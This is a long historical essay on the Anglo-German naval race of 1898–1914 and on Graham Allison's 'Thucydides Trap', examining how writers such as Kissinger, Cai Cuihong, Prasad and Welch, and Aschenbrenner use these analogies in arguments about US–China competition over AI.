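# The Anglo-German naval race and the Thucydides Trap in arguments about US–China AI rivalry

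## What happened in the Anglo-German naval race

In the Anglo-German naval race, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships from 1898 to about 1912, two years before they went to war. Writers on the US–China rivalry over advanced AI often cite it because it also involved a rising industrial power competing with an established one in an expensive technology that kept changing while both sides were buying it. Some see it as a warning that such a rivalry can lead to war, and others as evidence that a leader who spends enough can stay ahead.

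A few terms recur in these arguments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, for training and running AI models. Chip export controls are US and allied rules that limit China's purchases of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Two older terms come from the study of war. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to make itself safer make its rival less safe, so both arm. A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later.

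### Tirpitz's plan

In February 1896 Alfred von Tirpitz, then a rear admiral, considered how Germany might fight Britain at sea. In *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a letter to a fellow admiral, he wrote that Germany had no ports abroad, while the British had ports and coal everywhere. He therefore saw little hope in raiding British trade, which left the option of a battle fleet concentrated in the North Sea.

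He took over the Imperial Naval Office the next year and built that fleet through a series of laws. Sondhaus sets out the steps in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. The navy law of 1898 provided for nineteen battleships, and the law of 1900 doubled the number to thirty-eight. An amendment in 1906 added six large cruisers and allowed for bigger battleships. Another in 1908 cut each battleship's service life from twenty-five years to twenty, which brought replacements forward and raised the building rate from three capital ships a year to four. Capital ships were a navy's largest warships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. The last amendment, in 1912, added two ships and kept a third squadron permanently in service. Tirpitz wanted what he called an Iron Budget, under which ships would be replaced automatically and the Reichstag, the German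 parliament, could not shrink the fleet by withholding money. Asking for the ships in stages also hid the full size of the planned fleet from the Reichstag and the British government.

Tirpitz's risk theory held that a smaller fleet could deter a larger one. It started from a rule of thumb that many naval planners then accepted, which gave a fleet an even chance in battle if it had two ships for every three of the enemy's. Even if Britain defeated such a fleet, it would lose so many ships that it would be vulnerable to other naval powers. *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (Bellin, 2023) quotes Tirpitz's definition of a fleet so strong that even the most powerful enemy at sea would "imperil his own position in the world" by fighting it. Under the theory, a British government that understood this risk would rule out war and come to terms. *Naval Race between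 Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) calls the fleet a "geopolitical lever" for making Britain accept Germany as an equal global empire. The race only partly fits the security dilemma, because Tirpitz meant the fleet to put pressure on Britain as well as to protect Germany.

The theory also required that Britain be unable to build enough ships to keep a safe lead. According to Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, Britain would need at least ninety battleships to be certain of beating a German fleet of sixty, and Tirpitz thought Britain could neither pay for ninety nor man them. A February 1900 draft memo from Tirpitz's office, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, also cited Britain's "notorious difficulty" in recruiting sailors and noted that Germany would keep two-thirds of its battle-fleet tonnage in service, twice the British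 share.

Until the German fleet reached the two-thirds ratio, it would be worth attacking but too weak to defend itself. Germans called their fear of a preventive British attack the "Copenhagen complex", after the Royal Navy's destruction of the Danish fleet in harbour during the Napoleonic Wars. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, the civil lord of the Admiralty (the ministry that ran the Royal Navy), added to this fear by saying in a speech that the navy could strike before the other side had read in the papers that war had begun. Tirpitz tried to manage this danger by staying vague about his final aims and refusing to negotiate until the programme was complete.

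Tirpitz's scheme depended on Britain keeping its other enemies. But Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904, Japan destroyed most of Russia's navy in 1905, and Britain came to terms with Russia in 1907. Germany could no longer count on France or Russia to attack a weakened Royal Navy. Even so, Tirpitz's closest collaborator, Capelle (1911), still held in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet* that Britain could afford an arms race less well than Germany could. "England must and will come to us," he wrote, adding that if it came on unequal terms, naval policy would have ended in a fiasco.

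### The dreadnought and the scare of 1909

Britain completed HMS Dreadnought in December 1906, fourteen months after laying its keel. The ship carried ten twelve-inch guns instead of the usual mix of gun sizes, and its steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots. Battleships of this type became known as dreadnoughts. Many writers hold that the ship erased Britain's lead in older ships. It certainly made Tirpitz's programme more expensive, because Germany now had to pay for larger hulls and a wider canal between the Baltic and the North Sea.

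Britain slowed its naval building just as Germany sped up. The Liberals won the election of January 1906, many of them after promising to spend less on arms and more on social programmes. They authorised three capital ships that year, three in 1907 and two in 1908, when Germany authorised four. Then reports reached London that German yards had started on the 1909 ships early. Krupp, the main German arms maker, had expanded its works, and the German government was buying unusual amounts of nickel, which was used in guns and armour. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the German ambassador in January 1909 that Germany might have thirteen of the new ships by 1912, and seventeen or even twenty-one if its yards worked at full capacity.

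The cabinet split over how many ships to build. The Admiralty asked for six and then eight, while David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill would go no higher than four. In March Grey proposed that each country's naval attachés inspect the other's shipyards. The Germans refused because Tirpitz wanted to keep the size and quality of his newest designs secret. In Parliament, the Conservative leader Arthur Balfour assumed Germany would have twenty-one ships by the spring of 1912, while the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, assumed seventeen. A Conservative MP, George Wyndham, supplied the slogan "we want eight, and we won't wait!" The government proposed four ships at once and four more if German building made them necessary. In July it asked for the second four.

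The forecasts were wrong. Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee in March 1909 that Germany would have thirteen ships late in 1912. According to Sondhaus's construction dates, it had nine at the end of March 1912 and fourteen at the end of the year. German yards had collected some materials early, but they laid down only one ship ahead of schedule, by a month. Tirpitz had waited weeks to deny the rumour, which helped bring about the British programme that beat him.

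Britain took longer to fund the eight ships than to approve them. Lloyd George's "People's Budget" of April 1909 raised taxes on high incomes, land and inheritance to pay for both battleships and social spending. The House of Lords rejected it, which set off a constitutional crisis and an election, and the budget became law a year after he introduced it. In Germany, the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, took his own tax reform to the Reichstag in June 1909, lost the vote and resigned the following month. Britain's success in passing its tax increases and Bülow's failure to pass his reform mattered at least as much as anything that happened in the shipyards.

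### Counting the ships

The table separately counts the ships each government authorised in a given year's programme and the ships its yards had finished, which popular accounts often confuse. The figures are tallies from Sondhaus's ship-by-ship list. They include battlecruisers but not the Blücher, a German hybrid that the two navies classified differently.

| Year | Britain: authorised that year | Germany: authorised that year | Britain: total completed by year's end | Germany: total completed by year's end |
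|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1909 | 10 (two paid for by Australia and New Zealand) | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 1912 | 5 | 2 | 21 | 14 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 | 27 | 17 |
| 1914, to the end of July | – | – | 29 | 18 |

A ship took two to three years to build, so the authorised columns show political decisions, while the completed columns show how many ships could fight. In 1908 Germany led in the authorised column but had zero in the completed column. History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* shows how easily the two measures can be confused. Its table is presented as a count of battleships "possessed", but the British figure falls from three in 1907 to two in 1908, when Britain had lost none, so the numbers must be yearly additions of some kind.

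Published totals for August 1914 differ because they include different ships. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* counts only completed battleships, twenty British and thirteen German. *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914*, a list on Naval-History.Net, gives thirty-four and twenty-four. Its British figure includes two ships that Britain seized from Turkey, and its German figure adds up only if it includes a battlecruiser completed in 1917. Bönker's figures, forty-five and twenty-six, cover everything in service or under construction. Depending on the count, Britain's margin ranged from about 40 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

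### The Haldane mission and the offer of a pause

By the end of 1909, Britain and Germany were close to agreeing on the ratio between their fleets. Tirpitz would accept 15 to 10 in Britain's favor, and the Admiralty wanted 16 to 10. In Sondhaus's account, they did not reach a deal because Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain would not make a promise that endangered its understanding with France.

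The same obstacle defeated the best-known attempt at a settlement. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin after a German shipping magnate and a London financier had arranged the contact. *Doomed to failure* (Röhl 2014) recounts that the new chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had told the Kaiser that an agreement would bring colonies and "drive a wedge into the Triple Entente", the grouping of Britain, France and Russia. Tirpitz suspected a plot against his fleet. Haldane came home with a draft of the new navy law, which shocked the Admiralty because it was larger than expected. *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (Langhorne 1971) notes that the Germans wanted unconditional neutrality, which even a Liberal cabinet could not offer, and that on 18 March Bethmann rejected the most the British would offer. The talks did reduce the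 law from three ships to two.

On the same day, Churchill, who had argued for lower naval spending in 1909 but now headed the Admiralty, set out British policy in the House of Commons. In the speech, recorded in Hansard as *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, he explicitly set British naval strength against Germany's. Britain would keep a 60 per cent superiority in dreadnoughts over the existing German programme and lay down two ships for every one Germany added to it. He also proposed that both countries pause building in 1913, without negotiating a treaty. Germany was due to start three ships that year, and Britain would start five in response. If Germany built none, it would save £6–7 million, and Britain would not build its five.

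Churchill repeated the proposal a year later as a "naval holiday" for all nations. He argued in Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement* that a ship's value depended almost entirely on the ships it might meet, so powers that advanced together were in effect scrapping their own fleets every year and gaining nothing. The reasoning was sound, but a pause would have frozen a ratio that suited Britain, and Churchill himself said that it would leave relative strength unaltered. The German navy law also fixed the fleet's size and building dates, and the British naval attaché in Berlin reported late in 1913 that going back on it was "practically a constitutional impossibility". Germany began its three ships that year, and Britain began five. Bönker dismisses the holiday talk as propaganda. That seems too harsh for a proposal that included figures, though Churchill was certainly asking Germany to accept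 second place.

### How the race ended

By then the race was effectively over. Soon after the 1912 law passed, Capelle warned Tirpitz that its cost made any further request for naval increases impossible (Seligmann and Epkenhans 2024, *Decay*). Tirpitz said publicly that it was his last amendment. Britain had built more ships than Germany and kept making each class bigger and better armed, so the race became longer and each ship more expensive. German critics inside and outside the government had argued for years that the country should put its army first, and *The Origins of German Seapower* (Weir 1982) dates the Reichstag's turn back to the army to 1912. The large army bill of 1913 followed, and France and Russia soon responded to it (Roads to the Great War 2017). Both navies kept laying down ships, but Germany had stopped trying to change the ratio between the fleets.

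### What historians dispute

The familiar version of this story puts the German threat and the dreadnought at the centre of British policy. It comes mainly from the American historian Arthur Marder, who published major books on the Royal Navy in 1940 and 1961, and from Paul Kennedy, who built on his work. Kate Epstein, a historian at Rutgers University–Camden, objects that analysts of US–China relations keep using this version although its foundations are weak. Marder had four weeks with the Admiralty's records in 1938, and his access was restricted. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, who used far more of the archive, found that the Admiralty went on seeing France and Russia as at least as dangerous as Germany for longer than Marder allowed, and that it never gave up its global role to concentrate on the North Sea. They give more weight to state finance and Britain's hold on world trade than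 to the number of battleships.

Seligmann rejects the revisionist view. He argues that naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century, and that it is hard to see what threat Russia posed after 1905. Some revisionists hold that Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, meant to replace battleships with torpedo craft and battlecruisers. Seligmann answers that Britain had ordered thirty-two dreadnought battleships by August 1914.

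Judging by the ship lists, each side seems to be right about different years. Three of the four British capital ships in the 1905 programme were battlecruisers, as the revisionists would expect, and a government obsessed with Germany would be unlikely to have cut its programme to two ships in 1908. Only seven of the next thirty-eight ships were battlecruisers, and from 1909 ministers used German totals to argue about how many ships to build. Bönker dates the change to about the same time, arguing that other threats drove British building until well after 1906 and that Germany became a primary concern only with the law of 1908.

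### Did the race cause the war?

Sondhaus makes the boldest case that the naval race led to war. He argues that Britain's commitment to win, firm by the spring of 1910, made war inevitable because Germany had to back down or risk fighting. But Germany did largely back down at sea, and four years of peace followed. The two governments worked together during the Balkan crises of 1912–13, and the crisis of July 1914 began over Austria-Hungary and Serbia, not a naval quarrel. Tirpitz (1920) insisted in his memoirs, in *England and the German Fleet*, that the two countries were closer in 1914 than in 1896, when Germany had almost no fleet. He was defending his life's work and credited the fleet with the improvement, but he was right that relations had eased.

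A narrower claim about the race's influence is better supported. The German build-up gave Britain a reason to settle its disputes with France and Russia, and by 1912 the British and French navies were coordinating their fleets. So when Germany attacked France through Belgium, Britain had commitments and suspicions that it had lacked in 1898. Bönker denies that the race caused the decision for war, but thinks it influenced Britain's decision to join. He also argues that defeat in the race fed a panic among German elites that their country was losing its place as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for the gambles of July 1914. This is harder to prove because the same men were also worried about the growth of Russia's army.

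The naval race is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why Britain fought than of why a war began. That distinction matters for Graham Allison's reading of the rivalry as an example of the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. It matters equally for the hope that winning an arms race brings safety. In his foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023), a study of the dreadnought race, the defence scholar Phillip Karber observes that Britain won the battleship race and the two countries went to war anyway.

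## The Thucydides Trap and the warning of war

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, named the Thucydides Trap after the Greek historian who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. In *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, a summary of his argument for an American policy group, Allison adds that the rising power tends towards arrogance as the ruling one tends towards fear, and that politicians cannot risk letting a domestic rival look tougher on national security. Two governments in this state become "especially vulnerable to third-party provocations or even accidents". His standard example is the assassination of an archduke in 1914.

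### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

Allison's evidence is the *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a list compiled at his research centre, Harvard's Belfer Center. It covers sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four exceptions are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, the United States' overtaking of Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe after reunification.

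The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains how the team chose its cases. They went through general histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and noted every contest between a major ruling power and a rising one. Where historians disagreed, they followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They counted a case as war if the fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year.

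In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison uses the list to assess the risk of war between the United States and China. Maurer's review of the book, *Thucydides and the Tragedy of Athens* (2017), quotes its central judgement that "on the historical record, war is more likely than not".

The list of cases is too loosely defined to support that claim. Researchers at New York University who set out to replicate the study noted that it never formally defines "rising" or "ruling", and the Belfer team admit that there is no agreed measure of national power. Without one, a researcher who already knows that two countries fought can usually find a rising power and a fearful rival to explain the war. Peaceful shifts in power also attract fewer historians, so the list may leave some out. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, criticises the study for this kind of selection bias,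 as well as for unclear definitions and omitted variables. The Belfer team reply that selection bias cannot arise because they collected "the entire universe of cases", not a sample. But they also invite readers to send in more cases, and without sharp definitions nobody can tell whether the list is complete.

Even if the list is right, twelve wars in sixteen cases gives a rate of 75 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 50 to 90 per cent. That interval assumes the cases are independent, which they are not. The Hapsburgs appear in three of them, and Germany is the rising power in four, including two world wars, the second of which grew partly out of the first. The figure also cannot give the risk of war in a year or a decade, because it is not tied to a fixed period; the Hapsburg–Ottoman entry covers wars from 1526 to 1699. Finally, the list has no comparison group. Great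 powers fought one another constantly in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and the list cannot show whether rising powers and the powers they were displacing fought more often than the rest.

Allison replies that he never meant the file as "a database for statistical analysis". He uses the cases as analogies, to show how such rivalries work, and his book's appendix, "Seven Straw Men", addresses the complaint about the small number of cases. This is a fair defence of the case studies, but it does not support his claim that war is "more likely than not", and readers have taken his figures as a rate. *Maintaining America's Position Is the Real Goal* (2018), published in Cato Unbound, cites Allison for the finding that power passes peacefully in 25 per cent of cases.

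A looser version of the claim has better support. Lynch and Hoffman (2020) surveyed several studies of great-power transitions since 1500 and found that the vast majority of the transitions involved a war between great powers. This is a good reason to worry about a transition, but it doesn't establish how likely war is in the next one.

Other critics return to the Greek text. Platias and Trigkas argue in *Unravelling the Thucydides' Trap* that Allison's phrase rests on a misreading, and ask whether Athens and Sparta stumbled into war or chose it. Maurer makes a similar point from the speeches in Thucydides, where the Spartan king Archidamus urges his countrymen not to fight before they have the money and ships to win. Allison concedes this point quite readily. He complains that the most common misreading of his book is that it predicts war, and writes that "different choices would have produced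 different results".

### Britain and Germany in the case file

Allison calls Germany's challenge to Britain the "closest analogue" to the present rivalry between the US and China. His case file begins with the economic shift. Between 1860 and 1913, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 to 14.8 per cent, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6 per cent. Germany produced half as much steel as Britain before unification and twice as much by 1914.

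In Allison's account, Britain feared the German fleet. In 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, wrote that Germany was building its navy "from the point of view of war with us". Allison accepts that Germany wanted the ships to win Britain's respect. Instead, they pushed Britain to outbuild Germany and move closer to France and Russia. Of the claims about the naval race's part in the war, this is the best supported.

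Germany feared Russia. Russia announced a large expansion of its army in 1913, and observers expected it to outnumber Germany's by three to one in 1917. French money was paying for Russian railways that would let the army mobilise in two weeks. The German war plan assumed Russia would need six weeks, which would give Germany time to beat France first. Many German leaders therefore favoured a preventive war while they could still win one.

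The alliances then joined the two rivalries. After the assassination at Sarajevo, Germany fully backed Austria-Hungary because it feared that its only ally would collapse and leave it to face Russia alone. Germany then declared war on Russia and Russia's ally France. Its threat to crush France brought in Britain, which would not accept one power dominating the Continent. Allison concludes that the two rivalries bear "primary responsibility" for turning a Balkan conflict into a continental war.

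This is reasonable history, but it fits the Trap awkwardly. The file lists Russia as a supporter of the ruling power, Britain, and then describes it as a rising power that frightened Germany. Germany's fear of Russia led to a decision for war, and in that pair Germany was the established power. Britain, the ruling power in the pair that gives the case its name, was frightened too, but it responded by building ships and had won the naval race two years before the war. Allison deals with this by calling the German–Russian rivalry a second Thucydides Trap. But if a case may contain any number of traps, almost any war between great powers will have one. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?* objects more generally to the idea's exclusive focus on the leading states, and in 1914 Austria-Hungary and Serbia mattered a great deal.

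Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, two American foreign policy scholars, read the same case differently. They argue that a country whose position keeps improving has every reason to wait, and that it becomes dangerous when its long rise is about to end. One of their examples is Germany in 1914, which was encircled and watching Russia recover. If they are right, the warning sign would be Chinese leaders coming to believe that their country's power is peaking.

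Maurer objects that Allison says too little about the German army. Britain's Liberal cabinet argued and hesitated until German troops drove through Belgium towards Paris, and Maurer sees 1914 as a failure of deterrence. He also cites evidence that German leaders knew their Thucydides. The chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told the Kaiser that Germany was like Athens when it had to build its Long Walls before Sparta could stop it, and the Kaiser replied that he had been using the example for ten years. They took the comparison to mean that Germany should keep quiet and go on building.

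### What Allison wants Washington and Beijing to learn

Allison's hopeful example comes from the same period. Around 1900 the United States was outgrowing Britain, and Britain did not try to stop it. The Admiralty quietly left the American navy out when calculating how large its own fleet should be, and in 1904 its professional head called preparing for war with the United States "an utter waste of time". Britain gave way over disputed borders, fishing rights and the future Panama Canal. Allison's lesson is that Britain had learned to distinguish its vital interests from its other interests.

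Allison takes "five Cs" from the Cold War: caution, communication, constraints, compromise and cooperation. In practice these meant avoiding surprises in the other side's sphere of influence, setting up a hotline between the two capitals, signing arms control treaties, tolerating things each side hated, and working together against the spread of nuclear weapons. He also wants Washington and Beijing to keep third parties, such as Taiwan and North Korea, from starting a war. He admits that this is not a full plan. He had collected nine possible ways out of the Trap and was not ready to embrace any of them.

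The British example is less encouraging than Allison suggests. The Belfer Center's *Destined for War*, a short presentation of the book, credits the peaceful cases to "imaginative statecraft", but according to the case file, Britain faced nearer threats and had "little choice". Germany was one of those threats, and Britain was willing to give ground in the Americas because it needed its ships at home. The United States today has no rival more pressing than China that would give it a similar reason to make concessions.

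Maurer thinks such concessions would mean abandoning American allies in Asia, as Britain abandoned Canada over the Alaskan border. Maurer would rather deter China by rebuilding American strength. The Cato Unbound contributor rejects the question, because losing first place to China "would still constitute a failure, peaceful or not".

American Affairs' *Analogy and Strategy* argues that Edwardian America is a better match for China than the Kaiser's Germany. The United States had fifteen battleships in 1906, against Germany's thirty-one and Britain's sixty-one, and its challenge was mainly industrial. On this view, China also competes primarily in economics, and its military build-up is far below Germany's. Maurer disagrees, citing a forecast that the Chinese navy would have 500 combat ships by 2030. The trend in defence spending supports him. By Allison's figures, the United States outspent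 China by sixteen to one in 1996 but by only three to one some two decades later.

### How the comparison reached AI

The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine, published Allison's *The Clash of AI Superpowers* in 2020. In an essay on the magazine's website, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, he writes that he worked for a year with a leading figure from the technology industry to "sound an alarm" that China might within a decade overtake the United States in applying AI. They argued that the Communist Party treats AI as a matter of survival. They also raised unanswered questions about the dangers of an unconstrained AI arms race. These two concerns are in tension, because Allison, who named the Trap, was raising the kind of alarm about a rival's progress that Thucydides thought had moved Sparta.

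In 2021 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, explicitly compared the US and China to Britain and Germany before 1914. He told the Financial Times, for a column called *US and China must heed Kissinger's stark warnings*, that Britain and Germany had been so ill-informed about each other's aims that a seemingly unrelated murder set off the war. He thought AI made such ignorance worse. In the Cold War each side came to know the other's weapons in detail, but spy planes cannot photograph AI models, and neither Washington nor Beijing could tell who was ahead in AI or what a lead would allow.

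The naval race supports the part of this argument about capabilities. If British ministers could overestimate the German fleet as badly as they did in 1909, governments can also be wrong about software. But that mistake led Britain to build more ships, not to go to war. In July 1914, Germany could not be sure whether Britain would fight, and better information about weapons would not have resolved that uncertainty.

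By 2023 Kissinger had changed his emphasis. Bove (2023), in Fortune, reports Kissinger's interview with The Economist, in which he described a "classic pre-World War I situation" where neither side had much room for political concession and any disturbance could be catastrophic. He said war between two such powers had historically been inevitable, but he made an exception for the present "because of mutually assured destruction and artificial intelligence". On this view, AI had become, like nuclear weapons, terrible enough to make leaders hold back. Kissinger did not explain why AI would have that effect when no one had yet seen it used as nuclear weapons were at Hiroshima.

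When the two men wrote together later that year, they dropped the Anglo-German comparison. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, argue from nuclear history throughout and mention the First World War only once, to note that a second followed two decades later. The choice makes sense because they wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to open talks on AI, and the Cold War produced treaties to imitate, while Churchill's proposal for a naval holiday before 1914 failed. They also acknowledge that the nuclear model has limits, since private companies lead in AI, inspectors cannot count it as they count warheads, and it moves too fast for negotiations that take decades. Their essay belongs to the argument about AI and arms control, and it is a mistake to cite it as a use of the naval race.

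### Xi Jinping and the phrase

Xi has been responding to Allison for over a decade. In Seattle in 2015 he said there was "no such thing" as the Trap but, as Lesley Kennedy recounts for History.com, added that major powers could create one through repeated miscalculation. China's official news agency was harsher, and compared applying the idea to US–China relations with practising medicine from an ancient Greek textbook. In 2023 Xi told a visiting American senator that the Trap was not inevitable.

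On 14 May 2026, at a summit in Beijing, Xi asked Donald Trump whether their countries could "overcome" the Thucydides Trap and set a new pattern for relations between great powers. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, he used the phrase while pressing China's position on Taiwan. The Chinese foreign ministry said he warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Xi's offer of a better relationship thus came with a condition, and he used the Trap to describe what would follow if Washington refused it.

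On a visit to the White House in September, Xi said that the Trap "can be overcome". This time he meant to reassure. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, pairs this with another line from the visit, that China's national rejuvenation and making America great again could "go hand in hand". Wang takes Xi to mean that neither country needs to treat the other's success as a threat to its existence. Xi was also claiming equal standing, since he treated China's rise as largely accomplished.

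Neither summit did much about AI. Less than three weeks after the Beijing meeting, Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that he saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. He described two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between the superpowers. Wang writes that the governments remained deeply divided over AI, trade and geopolitical influence in September, and reports no breakthrough on any of them.

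### Whether AI tightens the Trap or loosens it

The fullest Chinese treatment of AI and the Thucydides Trap is *超越 "修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?", 2025), by Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai. Cai argues that AI speeds up shifts in power, and that it makes misjudgement more likely because outsiders cannot see what a model can do. Each side comes to fear that it is running out of time. The United States fears that it will lose its lead, and China fears that export controls will lock it into second place. Civilian AI is also easy to convert to military use, so ordinary technical progress looks like rearmament.

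Cai contrasts this with the ties between the two countries. Both depend on the same supply chain for chips and face dangers from AI that neither can handle alone, and their researchers read each other's papers and use each other's open-source code. Companies hold much of the power, so no government can monopolise it. Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry" and advises China to build its own chips and models while taking a larger part in global standards and research.

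The most direct test of the first of these ties is 1914. Britain and Germany were also closely bound by trade, yet they went to war. The Doughboy Foundation's *Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War* describes Europe that summer as a close-knit community of states that gave in to its anxieties. Cai claims that dependence raises the cost of fighting, which is surely true, but it was also true in 1914.

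Nuclear weapons are a stronger reason to think the pattern has broken. All twelve wars on Allison's list began before anyone had an atomic bomb, and both cases since 1945 stayed peaceful. Two cases prove little, but the mechanism is fairly clear. German generals in 1914 could imagine winning a preventive war against Russia, whereas nobody can sensibly imagine winning one against a country able to destroy their cities in reply. Allison accepts that nuclear weapons and trade both lower the risk, but he replies that war can also come through a crisis neither side wanted, over an ally or a disputed island. The Cold War's near-misses support his point. Kissinger and Allison also worry that AI might erode nuclear deterrence.

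Germany took half a century to triple its share of world manufacturing. Cai thinks AI could produce a comparable shift within a few years, leaving far less time to adjust or negotiate. Cai's own figures show that the apparent urgency depends on the measure used. American and Chinese models went from a double-digit gap on major benchmarks in 2023 to near parity in 2024, which would suggest to Washington that its lead was vanishing. But the United States holds about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 14 per cent, which would suggest no need to hurry.

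Speed alone probably matters less than a perceived deadline. The German argument for preventive war rested on a forecast that by 1917 it would be too late. A government convinced that its rival would reach AGI first, by a particular year, would face the same kind of deadline, even if the forecast was as wrong as the Admiralty's in 1909. Texas National Security Review's roundtable on Allison's book includes a related warning that leaders who believe the structure of world politics is pushing them towards conflict may arm and respond more aggressively. Cai sees this already happening over chips, as the United States tightens its controls for fear that China will catch up, and China rushes to replace what it cannot buy, which makes Washington more anxious.

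## The argument that the United States must stay ahead

American officials usually call for staying ahead of China in AI without explaining why. In clips played on Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially" and that he wants to keep it that way, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Two essays supply the missing reasoning. One relies on the Anglo-German naval race, which the other, better-known essay does not mention.

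### A race without a finish line

In *AI Race*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch respond to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. They distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a clear finish line and a permanent result, and positions along the way do not matter. An indefinite race has no finish line. Each competitor's position matters at every moment, and a loser can always come back. They compare an indefinite race to two hikers running from a bear, each of whom only has to stay ahead of the other.

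They use the Anglo-German naval race as their historical example of an indefinite race. They write that neither country could gain an irreversible edge, because if Britain built one dreadnought, Germany could build two.

Prasad and Welch get some of the history wrong. They give Germany four dreadnoughts in 1908 and Britain two, but those are the numbers each government authorised that year, and Germany had not yet completed any. They also have Germany building two ships for every British one, when it was Churchill who promised in 1912 that Britain would build two for every German one. Germany then gave up trying to change the ratio, which shows that a race with no finish line can still end when one side decides it can no longer pay. This supports the case for a lead better than anything Prasad and Welch take from the episode, though the end of the race did not keep Britain out of the war.

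Prasad and Welch then argue that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan if they saw that China had drawn level with the United States but did not expect this to last. They call this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase they take from Nick Mulder, a historian at Cornell. Mulder's examples are the Chinese Nationalists in 1937, some of whom wanted to fight Japan before it grew stronger, and Japan in 1941, which expected to become ever more dependent on the United States. The essay concludes that the United States should widen its lead to deter Xi Jinping, unless fears about AI safety become overwhelming.

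Mulder's examples fit that conclusion badly. Japan attacked because it expected its position to get worse, and a steadily growing American lead would give Chinese leaders the same expectation. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI work, if it thought US companies were nearing AGI. The naval race also gives Prasad and Welch little support. Britain had a large advantage over the young German fleet, and many Germans expected a surprise attack, but it never came. The better example from those years is the German generals who wanted to fight Russia before its army outgrew theirs.

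Prasad and Welch also make an economic argument. Germany and Japan began the Second World War with better-equipped or better-handled forces and lost to countries that could produce far more. If China developed economically transformative AI first, they argue, the gap between the two economies could grow exponentially in its favour. This conflicts with their claim that the AI race has no finish line, because a country that opened a gap that compounded every year would have won: its rival could not catch up.

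In a caveat to the naval example, ChinaTalk's editor notes that navies invested too little in submarines before the First World War, and that many people were shocked in the Second by how much more aircraft carriers mattered than battleships. A country could likewise lead in the wrong part of AI. Bauschard suggests that the United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI running in more factories, hospitals and phones. American policymakers do not agree on what to measure. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, judges success by market share, which favours selling abroad, including to China. At the same event, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that America's edge in chips might be its only remaining advantage and that the government should protect it.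 Both men want the United States to stay ahead, but their views imply opposite policies on chip exports.

### A race that someone wins

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that one country could win the AI race permanently through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. A country that had it would in effect employ billions of tireless scientists and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as great a military advantage as a lead of twenty or thirty years gave the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition beat Iraq in a hundred-hour ground war, and 292 of its troops died, compared with at least 20,000 Iraqis. He expects the leading country could even find and destroy a rival's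 nuclear forces. Other writers call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival.

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could lose. He argues that China can already make adequate chips, builds power stations much faster, and could steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He also wants the lead for safety reasons. A two-month lead would leave no margin, but with a two-year lead the United States could "cash in" part of it to make sure that its systems were under control, and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting its rules.

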